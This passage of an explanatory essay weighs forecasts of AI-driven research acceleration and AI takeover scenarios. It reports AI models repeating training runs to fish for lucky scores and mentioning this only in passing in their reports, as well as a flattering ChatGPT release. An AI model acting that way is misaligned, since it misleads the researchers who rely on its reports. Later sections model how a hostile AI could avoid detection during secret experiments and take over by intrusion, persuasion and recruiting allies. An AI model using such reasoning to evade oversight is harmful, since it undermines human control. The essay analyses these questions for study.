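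TasteVal also makes research easier by supplying a quick, accurate score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from Claude Opus 5.0 on four of the problems, its efficiency fell by about half, although with so few problems this could be chance. They also chose the problems, whereas a researcher has to decide which ones are worth solving. In a separate test by Anthropic, models judge which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with about 77% for other researchers and about 50% for guessing.

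*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test of whether AI can make an advance of its own. The research group Epoch AI gave 3,000 processor-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a better method for the later stages of training. People had recently published such a method, in which a model learns from its own mistakes, but neither AI had seen it. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by borrowing from older methods, and Fable 5 achieved no real gain.

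Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by luck. If scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will typically be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the new method has no effect. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model), but mentioned them only in passing in its final report.

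This was a hard test, because Epoch compared the models with a published success. Many human researchers would also fail to produce an advance of that size on demand. But a lab that wants to automate its research needs some successes of this kind and reports it can trust. If it can't trust the reports, people have to check every result, and the research can't go much faster than they can check.

### More thinking with the same computers

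Suppose AI overcomes these weaknesses. A lab could then have the equivalent of millions of excellent researchers, but they would share the same processors for their experiments. Davidson examined this limit in an earlier essay, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), using a formula that economists apply to workers and machines:

pace of progress = (½ × thinking^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

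Compute means computing power for experiments. Today's levels of thinking and compute are both set to 1, so today's pace of research is also 1. ρ (rho) measures how well one can substitute for the other. If ρ is negative, more thinking helps less and less unless compute grows too.

If ρ = −0.2 and thinking grows without limit while compute stays at 1, thinking^(−0.2), which is 1 divided by the fifth root of thinking, shrinks towards zero. The formula then gives (½)^(−5) = 2⁵ = 32, so even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make progress only about 32 times as fast as today.

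| Thinking multiplied by | Pace if ρ = 0 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 | 5.7 |

With ρ = −1, this formula is the same as the one for a laboratory that spends half its time thinking and half waiting for experiments. Such a laboratory can at most double its pace by thinking faster.

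Critics at Epoch AI cite a study of American manufacturing that implies ρ = −0.4. Davidson thinks ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He notes that economists usually estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of workers to machines changes by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would multiply the amount of thinking by thousands or more. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero. This may be because companies gradually reorganize their work around whatever they have plenty of, which fast-thinking AIs might do in a lab within days.

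Those estimates also come from adding more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

Davidson's best argument is that researchers need experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. If a better algorithm reaches the same performance with half the compute, the lab can run twice as many experiments on the same machines. It may be that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count. The world has been able to run fewer of those over the past ten years, because the largest models have grown faster than the total supply of compute, but Davidson points out that progress did not slow as a result.

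TasteVal supports this argument, since a researcher who chooses experiments twice as efficiently gets as much from one hour of processor time as others get from two. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the probability of an explosion driven by better research judgment alone rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, because it assumes the trend will continue and also holds for experiments much larger than theirs.

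Davidson's other main argument is weaker. He finds a maximum speed-up below about 30 implausible, given how much clever researchers could gain by running smaller experiments, stopping bad ones early and having better ideas. That may be right, but it is a judgment about the quantity the formula is supposed to estimate. In his later essay for Forethought, he concedes that some improvements work better in models trained with more compute and data. He thinks this dependence could very plausibly prevent an explosion if progress would have been half as fast without growing compute.

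A commenter on the 2025 essay objects that the formula assumes labs currently have thinking and compute in balance, when the ceiling depends on which of the two is scarcer. In the commenter's example, a lab with today's computers and only one researcher, who thinks slowly, could use the same formula to reach the absurd conclusion that billions of brilliant colleagues would make it only a few times faster. Davidson's own estimate in 2025 was a 10–40% chance that better software would have the same effect as at least 100,000 times more training compute within a year, without new hardware.

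Evidence from inside the companies does not yet settle the value of ρ. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities. METR estimates that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because it used AI in its research. METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it is not confident about this. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence METR found most informative.

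A doubling in the pace of research would be consistent with nearly any ceiling on that pace. By the formula, doubling the pace takes 4 times as much thinking if ρ is 0 and 5.2 times as much if ρ is −0.4, and nobody can measure a lab's total thinking accurately enough to tell these apart. The difference would become obvious only after thinking had grown a hundredfold or more.

More direct evidence comes from tests of whether thinking can replace experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think more between experiments, it used compute 1.38 times as efficiently, though this too could be chance. They also asked models to predict experimental scores in advance, since a model that could do this perfectly would not need to run the experiments. The best models' errors were about halfway between the minimum that random variation allows and the errors of a simple rule that predicts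 the same score as last time. In a survey of OpenAI's researchers, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep their AI agents for three months. Better thinking is evidently worth a lot of compute at the moment, but the survey can't show whether it would still be worth as much after a thousandfold increase.

### When the human examples run out

AI researchers might also run short of data. In a Forethought essay, Davidson distinguishes three kinds of shortage. With a shortage of quantity, a developer needs more data of a kind it already has, such as encyclopedia articles. With a shortage of quality, it needs better demonstrations of skills its data already cover. With a shortage of coverage, its data leave out some knowledge or skill. For example, a company may have thousands of finished financial models in spreadsheets but no record of how an expert builds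 one.

He then asks which shortages would matter in each of three phases.

| Phase | Data that may run short | Delay Davidson expects |
|---|---|---|
| AI comes to match people at AI research | All three kinds | Possibly significant |
| AI research speeds itself up | Quality and coverage | Probably less than a doubling of the time |
| AI learns most other jobs | Coverage | In competitive industries, about a year to automate most work |

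He says little about the first phase, except that there is plenty of computer code to learn from but much less data that demonstrates good research judgment. He doesn't expect the quantity of data to be a problem in the second phase, because researchers can use the same data in every experiment and much of the progress consists of learning more from less data.

Data quality is a harder problem. Companies now pay experts to demonstrate their work, and they build practice tasks from software that people have written. Once an AI is better than the experts, it has to create its own examples. It could think for a long time about a problem and then learn to reach the same answer quickly, or it could set itself problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Davidson thinks this will work but take more effort. Setting up such practice is still difficult for OpenAI's agents, which succeed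 in only 29% of tasks that involve building environments for training and testing models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report.

Davidson calls the problem with coverage the paradigm tax. Today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If an AI invents a replacement, nobody will have written about it yet. The AI can describe its invention in a paper and train its successor on the paper, but current models don't learn a subject well from a single paper, so the AI would first have to produce a large and varied collection of examples. An AI that matches human researchers on well-documented methods might therefore fall behind them on the methods it invents.

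Epoch's test provides some evidence for this. Newer models had probably seen the paper describing the human training method, and they remembered its details. Owen and Bye report that these models still did not match its result. GPT-6 Astra came closest, using a partial version of the method, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce it and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also failed to match the result when given the full text of the paper.

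Davidson argues that the tax would slow an explosion without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose that without the tax, the first three major advances would take 12, 8 and 5.3 months, each two-thirds as long as the one before. If the tax adds 50% to every step, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, so progress still speeds up. But if the tax grew with each step, multiplying the time by 1.5, then by 1.5² and then by 1.5³, every advance would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate.

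The tax might grow like this if each new method were less similar than the last to anything people had written about. Davidson instead expects the tax to disappear, because AI systems will eventually learn well from a few documents. That seems plausible, but it requires the AI to make large gains in sample efficiency while the tax still applies.

### From AI research to everything else

At the end of such an explosion, the AI would be superb at AI research but might know little about running a hospital or a shipyard. Davidson accepts that a trained network often does badly on unfamiliar work, but his argument rests on the algorithm that trained it, which can carry over to new kinds of work. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it also worked for images, sound and robot control. Human brains evolved for hunting and gathering, yet people use them for abstract mathematics. Evolution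 did not select for that ability, whereas an AI company could deliberately look for a learning method that carries over. It could develop one on coding and mathematics, test it on computer games, accounting software and tangled government IT systems, and keep changing it until it worked on all of them.

The AI would then need data about real jobs. Davidson's plan to record 1,000 people in each job for four months would need their employers' permission, which many would refuse because their data give them their advantage over competitors. Davidson thinks AI developers could pay more than the data are worth to the company, or agree to train a separate AI that only that company may use. He admits that companies might not trust such a promise and that employees might resist being replaced. But he expects that once one company in a competitive industry had automated its work, the others would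 follow.

Reed observes that AI systems get good at what they practice. The written record of most jobs leaves out the steps, so he compares learning from it to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Code is an exception, because the text is the work itself. He also cites a company that builds practice tasks for AI, where an engineer may spend a week fixing a single weakness in a leading model. He argues that developers would not need to do this if skills transferred easily between tasks.

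Reed does not think simulated practice can fill the gap, because an AI inside a data centre could not tell whether it was really improving. In one well-known test, AI systems fix problems in real software projects, and the projects' maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that the automated grader accepted. An AI that trained against such graders for a year might mostly learn to satisfy them. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

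Reed, following the economist Friedrich Hayek, argues that the AI also could not simulate what people want, because their preferences become known only through the choices they make. His example is the board game Twilight Imperium, which takes about twelve hours to play. He spends weeks preparing a strategy, and the other players make it useless within five minutes.

A player who learned as much from one game as Reed learns from twenty would soon beat him, although each game would still take twelve hours. So Reed's argument about preferences is strong against the claim that an AI would know everything when it leaves the data centre, but weaker against the claim that it would learn quickly afterwards.

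Reed anticipates this reply. He doubts that anyone could develop an excellent learning method without a varied set of real problems to test it on, and he points out that evolution had such a set. Davidson also uses the example of evolution, but to argue that a method can work far beyond the problems that shaped it. Both expect an AI fresh from the data centre to lack the data for most jobs, but they disagree about whether the problems available inside a computer are varied enough to produce a learning method that also works outside.

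The history of the transformer partly supports Davidson. The same basic design worked in many fields, but people tested and adjusted it in each one using real data. In the orbit experiments, the network learned Newtonian forces only after researchers changed how it received positions and how far back its input went. An AI could make such adjustments much faster than people if it could check them against reality. AI companies already have a lot of contact with reality through their customers, and Reed's isolated data centre is an extreme case. His objection would matter most if a company kept its best system secret and trained it mainly on its own tests.

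## Takeover scenarios that depend on new technology

An AI that became brilliant inside a data centre would still have to act on the outside world to take control of it. In some scenarios, it secretly develops a technology that people have no defense against. It must get the technology to work before anyone notices and stops it, so its success depends heavily on how many experiments it needs and how long they take. In other scenarios, the AI uses only what people already know how to do.

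### Machines that copy themselves

Yudkowsky gave the best-known example in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that an AI much smarter than people will kill everyone. In his scenario, an AI with internet access gets help making a tiny factory from people who don't know its purpose. The factory builds molecular machines that copy themselves, spread around the world and kill everyone at once. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound because he expects a real superintelligence to do at least as well. He also says that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, but that he has heard this less often since AlphaFold 2.

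AlphaFold is weaker support than he suggests, since it learned from protein structures measured over fifty years, and nobody has a similar archive of artificial machines that copy themselves. But living cells are natural machines that copy themselves, and Yudkowsky and Soares base their case on cells in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and they can double in number in less than a day. Evolution produced them slowly and with a severe handicap, because it rarely finds improvements that require several changes at once, whereas an engineer can change five parts of a design in an afternoon. Even a mutation with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations on average to spread through a population of 100,000.

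The supplement also relies on Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems* (1992), which describes machines that would build things by putting individual atoms in place, including factories that would double in number every hour. At that rate, with enough energy and material, a factory weighing a trillionth of a gram would become a kilogram of factories in about 50 hours, so nearly all of the delay would come before the first factory worked.

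Yudkowsky and Soares guess that this delay would be short. The problem looks to them "mostly like a cognitive challenge", and they don't expect the testing to take very long. They offer little specific support for this guess beyond their general argument that thinking can replace many experiments, but they say their book doesn't depend on it. In the book's main story, an AI causes a disease and people turn to it for a cure. According to The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict this particular scenario. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they call the technologies in the book's ending speculative and say it is easier to predict that a superintelligence's technology would end up close to the limits of physics.

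Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book relies on parables and fiction instead of evidence. The criticism seems fair when it comes to how fast new technology could be developed, because knowing what physics allows tells us little about how many experiments it would take to develop it.

### What happened when people tried

titotal, who also disputed the claim about the falling apple, looked into the history of such machines in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023). In the early 2000s, a group led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle planned to build diamond-like structures atom by atom, and hoped to have molecular factories on the market by 2030. Almost all of their work was theoretical. In one paper, they simulated a tool that was supposed to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The better of two versions failed four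 times out of five. A later paper reported that, in a more advanced simulation, the same tool worked every time.

The disagreement between these papers is a good argument for experiments. Nobody can solve the exact equations for so many electrons, so every simulation uses approximations, and here the simulations produced opposite results for one small step. A superintelligence might find better approximations, but it would still have reason to check by experiment whether the atoms stayed where the tool had put them.

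Only one team in the project did experiments. Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurry images of its surface. The tip of their microscope kept losing its shape, and each time they had to move it to a metal sample to repair it. They then switched to silicon, which went much better. Moriarty told titotal that nobody had yet used such a microscope to assemble even a simple three-dimensional structure from single atoms. Yudkowsky guessed in 1999 that molecular factories would arrive by 2010. titotal guesses that they are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all.

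A commenter objected that the current rate is irrelevant, because the question is what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. The commenter put the chance of some very powerful kind of molecular factory at about 50%, but the chance of a diamond-like one at only about 5%. titotal replied that an AI working in secret would have to either employ people in laboratories and work at their pace, or wait for people to build it an automated laboratory, which would probably take more than a few years. The commenter thought that people could do the physical work for the AI, and that an AI with the support of an obedient country could have its laboratory within a year or two. titotal answered that someone in that country would reveal the secret, and that an AI able to prevent this would hardly need nanotechnology.

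titotal's last point is hard to get around. A superintelligence that already controlled a country might well invent such machines, but in this scenario the machines have to come first. His point about laboratories has become weaker since 2023, because robots can now run large batches of experiments that an AI has designed, although people still have to step in often.

titotal also stresses that one impossible step ruins a design, while Yudkowsky and Soares stress that engineers need only one design that works. If a design has ten difficult steps, each with a 50% chance of being possible, its chance of working is 1 in 1,024. With 1,000 such designs, the chance that at least one works is about 62% if their chances are independent. If the designs all share an obstacle, such as tools that stick to each other, the chance could be far lower. Even if one design works, the AI still has to find out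 which one.

### How far ahead an AI could plan

Kaj Sotala considers how quickly an AI could become powerful in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016). He takes seriously the objection that uncertainty grows as a forecast looks further ahead, until extra computing power no longer helps. For instance, if an error doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions ten times as accurately extends a forecast by only 3.3 days.

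Sotala replies that people may be nowhere near the limit of how well events can be predicted. In one forecasting tournament, the best participants predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. An AI also wouldn't need a complete plan at the start. A chess expert can't work out the whole game in advance, but beats a beginner by responding better to each position.

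Another objection, from the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, is that learning requires interaction with the world, which takes time. Sotala grants that physics would probably need new experiments. But he thinks an AI could concentrate on subjects it can learn from existing records or by practicing on its own, such as mathematics, software security and, with the help of recorded conversations, social skills. He concludes that a takeover within days or weeks is still plausible.

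He reaches this conclusion partly because he could find no practical minimum for the time required, but that is weak evidence that it would happen so fast. His argument also supports a takeover through computers and persuasion much better than one that depends on new machines.

### The chance of being noticed

Every month of experiments gives people another chance to discover a secret project. A simple model shows how much this matters, although its inputs are only illustrative. Suppose the AI needs ten rounds of three weeks each, about as long as the later rounds of the Ginkgo protein experiment. The project lasts 30 weeks, or 6.9 months. If the chance that someone notices it is 10% a month, then

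chance of staying unnoticed = (1 − 0.10)^6.9 ≈ 48%

If better reasoning cuts the ten rounds to three, the project takes nine weeks, or 2.1 months, and the chance rises to 80%. The table gives the results for other levels of risk.

| Chance of being noticed each month | Unnoticed after ten rounds | Unnoticed after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 98% |
| 10% | 48% | 80% |
| 30% | 9% | 48% |
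| 50% | 1% | 24% |

Better reasoning can reduce the number of rounds of experiments an AI needs, but this makes little difference to its risk of being caught if almost nobody is looking. Closer monitoring can also cancel out the improvement. If each round takes a month and the monthly risk of detection rises from 10% to 30%, an AI that needs three rounds is about as likely to be caught as one that needed ten rounds before.

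Preparation could matter more than the experiments. If the AI first had to spend a year getting a laboratory built, with a 10% risk of being noticed each month, its overall chance of staying unnoticed would fall to 14% with ten rounds of experiments and 23% with three. Better reasoning would reduce the risk from preparation only if it also sped up construction.

The model uses the same risk for every month, but people may be unable to recognize the project. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they can't, and a risk of 20% a month if they can. The average risk in the first month is still 10%, but the chance of getting through ten rounds is 61% instead of 48%. People who notice something odd may also fail to stop it. The risk may instead depend on how many people and machines take part, not on how long the work lasts. An AI that packed the same experiments into fewer rounds would then gain little.

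Better inputs would require studies that hardly anyone has done. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Epoch AI argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI will become, but not about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, expects that within a year or two of starting to invent on a large scale, AIs will develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light. Epoch asks researchers to test such claims by choosing one technology and defining it precisely, stating their assumptions about the AIs (such as their number, speed and access to robots), and then estimating how long the work would take. Epoch knows of only one public example, in which Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system and found that an economy with abundant robot labor could double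 it in weeks.

Epoch AI argues that a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do would be useful even if, as some say, nobody can model one. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build molecular factories within a few years, smarter ones could too.

Such calculations have sometimes worked well. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that liquid fuels could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel and that gunpowder could not. But Epoch admits that it picked its examples from the successes. Tsiolkovsky also did not calculate how long it would take to build such a rocket, and no rocket reached space for another 41 years. For a secret project, the most useful estimates would include the number of rounds of experiments needed.

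### Acting before the facts are in

An AI might act before it knows that its plan will work, for example by building something that works under several possibilities. If Anyone Builds It points out that the engineers who first built GPS satellites provided for two kinds of clock, one that used Einstein's theory and one that did not. In 1977 they launched a test satellite with a relativity correction that they could switch on. They left it off for about three weeks, saw the clock run fast by almost exactly the predicted amount, and then switched it on.

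This was easy because there were only two possibilities and one satellite could allow for both. Ten independent yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and there may be no single device that works for all of them. The truth may also be something the AI did not consider, like the clashing ingredients that spoiled the first batch of reactions in Google's chemistry project.

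The AI could also learn from a small step that it can reverse. OpenAI did something like this by accident when it released a flattering version of ChatGPT and withdrew it within days. But a small trial may not predict what happens on a large scale, and some steps can't be reversed. A machine that copies itself, for example, would be hard to recall. Each trial also adds a round of experiment and may alert people. A hostile AI would not get a thousand failed attempts, because people would notice. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a friendly AI that tries to destroy the chips other AIs run on.

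Or the AI could make a single attempt and accept the risk. In 2012, NASA lowered the Curiosity rover onto Mars from a hovering platform, a maneuver that could not be fully rehearsed on Earth. The maneuver worked the first time, but engineers had spent years testing the parts, and about half of all missions to Mars have failed.

A plan with 20 untested steps has a 36% chance of success if each step has a 95% chance of working, and an 82% chance if each step has a 99% chance. In the example with ten rounds and a 10% monthly risk, testing would leave the AI with at most a 48% chance of success. Skipping the tests would give it better odds if each of the 20 steps had more than about a 96% chance of working. But the AI would have to judge those chances correctly without testing, and it could be wrongly confident, as Einstein was about his draft theory.

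One of the main worries in *AGI Ruin* is that people will get only one try at making a dangerously capable AI safe, because nobody would survive a failure. An AI that tries to take over might also get only one try, if people shut it down when it fails. But people may build many such AIs and would have to survive every attempt. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success and people learned nothing from the failures, the chance that at least one of seven attempts succeeded would be 52%.

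### Takeover without new science

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity without any scientific breakthrough. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from a report by Cotra, he calculates that the computers that trained the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population, for about a year. The copies could earn money, buy more computers, recruit human allies, break into computer systems and manufacture military equipment.

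Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that AIs everywhere want to overthrow humanity and work together, which is a very large assumption. titotal doubts that even superintelligences would cooperate so well, since some might gain more by betraying the others to humans. But if they did cooperate, they would need to learn much less about the world than an AI that had to invent molecular machines. The table gives rough estimates of how soon the AIs would learn whether each method was working.

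| Method | Time until the result is clear | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Computer intrusion | Seconds | Getting past defenders who respond |
| Persuasion | Minutes for opinions, months for lasting effects | Winning real loyalty |
| Earning money | Seconds to months | Building up capital and customers |
| Making known kinds of machines | Weeks to months | Building factories and getting materials |

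An AI that attacks software can often see within seconds whether an attempt has worked, so it could make thousands of attempts in a day. But in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with Cotra, Narayanan says that the consequences of errors matter separately from how easily an AI can collect data. If each attack on a real target had a 1% chance of exposing the AI, its chance of remaining hidden after 100 attacks would be only 37%. Defenders can automate their work too. Narayanan mentions a contest that ended in 2016, in which automated systems had to defend computers within seconds against other automated systems. He wants such contests held regularly, and says that if attackers gained an advantage as AI improved, it might be time to consider slowing AI down.

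Narayanan and Kapoor's general answer to takeover scenarios is that being capable is not the same as having power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). An AI may be able to work out a brilliant plan without having the money, access or authority to carry it out. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, and that this would remain true even if AI systems improved themselves. Their argument is a good reason to control what AI systems are allowed to do. It is less reassuring if people remove the limits themselves, as Karnofsky expects them to when they put huge numbers of AIs to work throughout the economy.

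Cotra also doubts that outside limits would slow the most dangerous uses, because regulation and caution hold back a hospital that wants to use AI but not someone who ignores the law. She worries that companies will use their best systems almost entirely for AI research, so the public will see little of what those systems can do until late. Narayanan replies that better measurement would give people earlier warning. He would change his mind about much of this if outsiders could see inside the companies and saw AI systems leading teams and moving large sums of money.

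Karnofsky expects some early warnings, but they might not be enough. He compares the situation to a civil war, in which people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win. In his scenario, everybody can see the AIs at work, but it is hard to know what they would do if they had the chance, and no period without trouble, however long, would settle that.

### A trial with 153 beginners

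Known technology still requires people or robots to do the physical work. In the same conversation, Cotra asked Narayanan what should happen if a trial showed that AI could guide untrained people through dangerous biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that addresses part of this question. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

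The participants had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks, such as growing human cells and joining pieces of DNA. The main measure of success was completing all three of the core tasks. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without AI (6.6%). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

AI may still have helped a little. People who used it got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and they succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues combined the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

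So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI raised the success rate from 6.6% to 9.2%, also a 1.4-fold increase, a trial would need about 1,600 people in each group to detect it reliably. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds.

The trial is some evidence against the idea that an AI could rely on just anyone to do its laboratory work, at least with the models of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. The trial did not test later models, AI systems that control laboratory robots, or trained biologists, who can recognize a wrong answer and ask better questions. But it was easier than a real project in some ways, because the participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the separate tasks.
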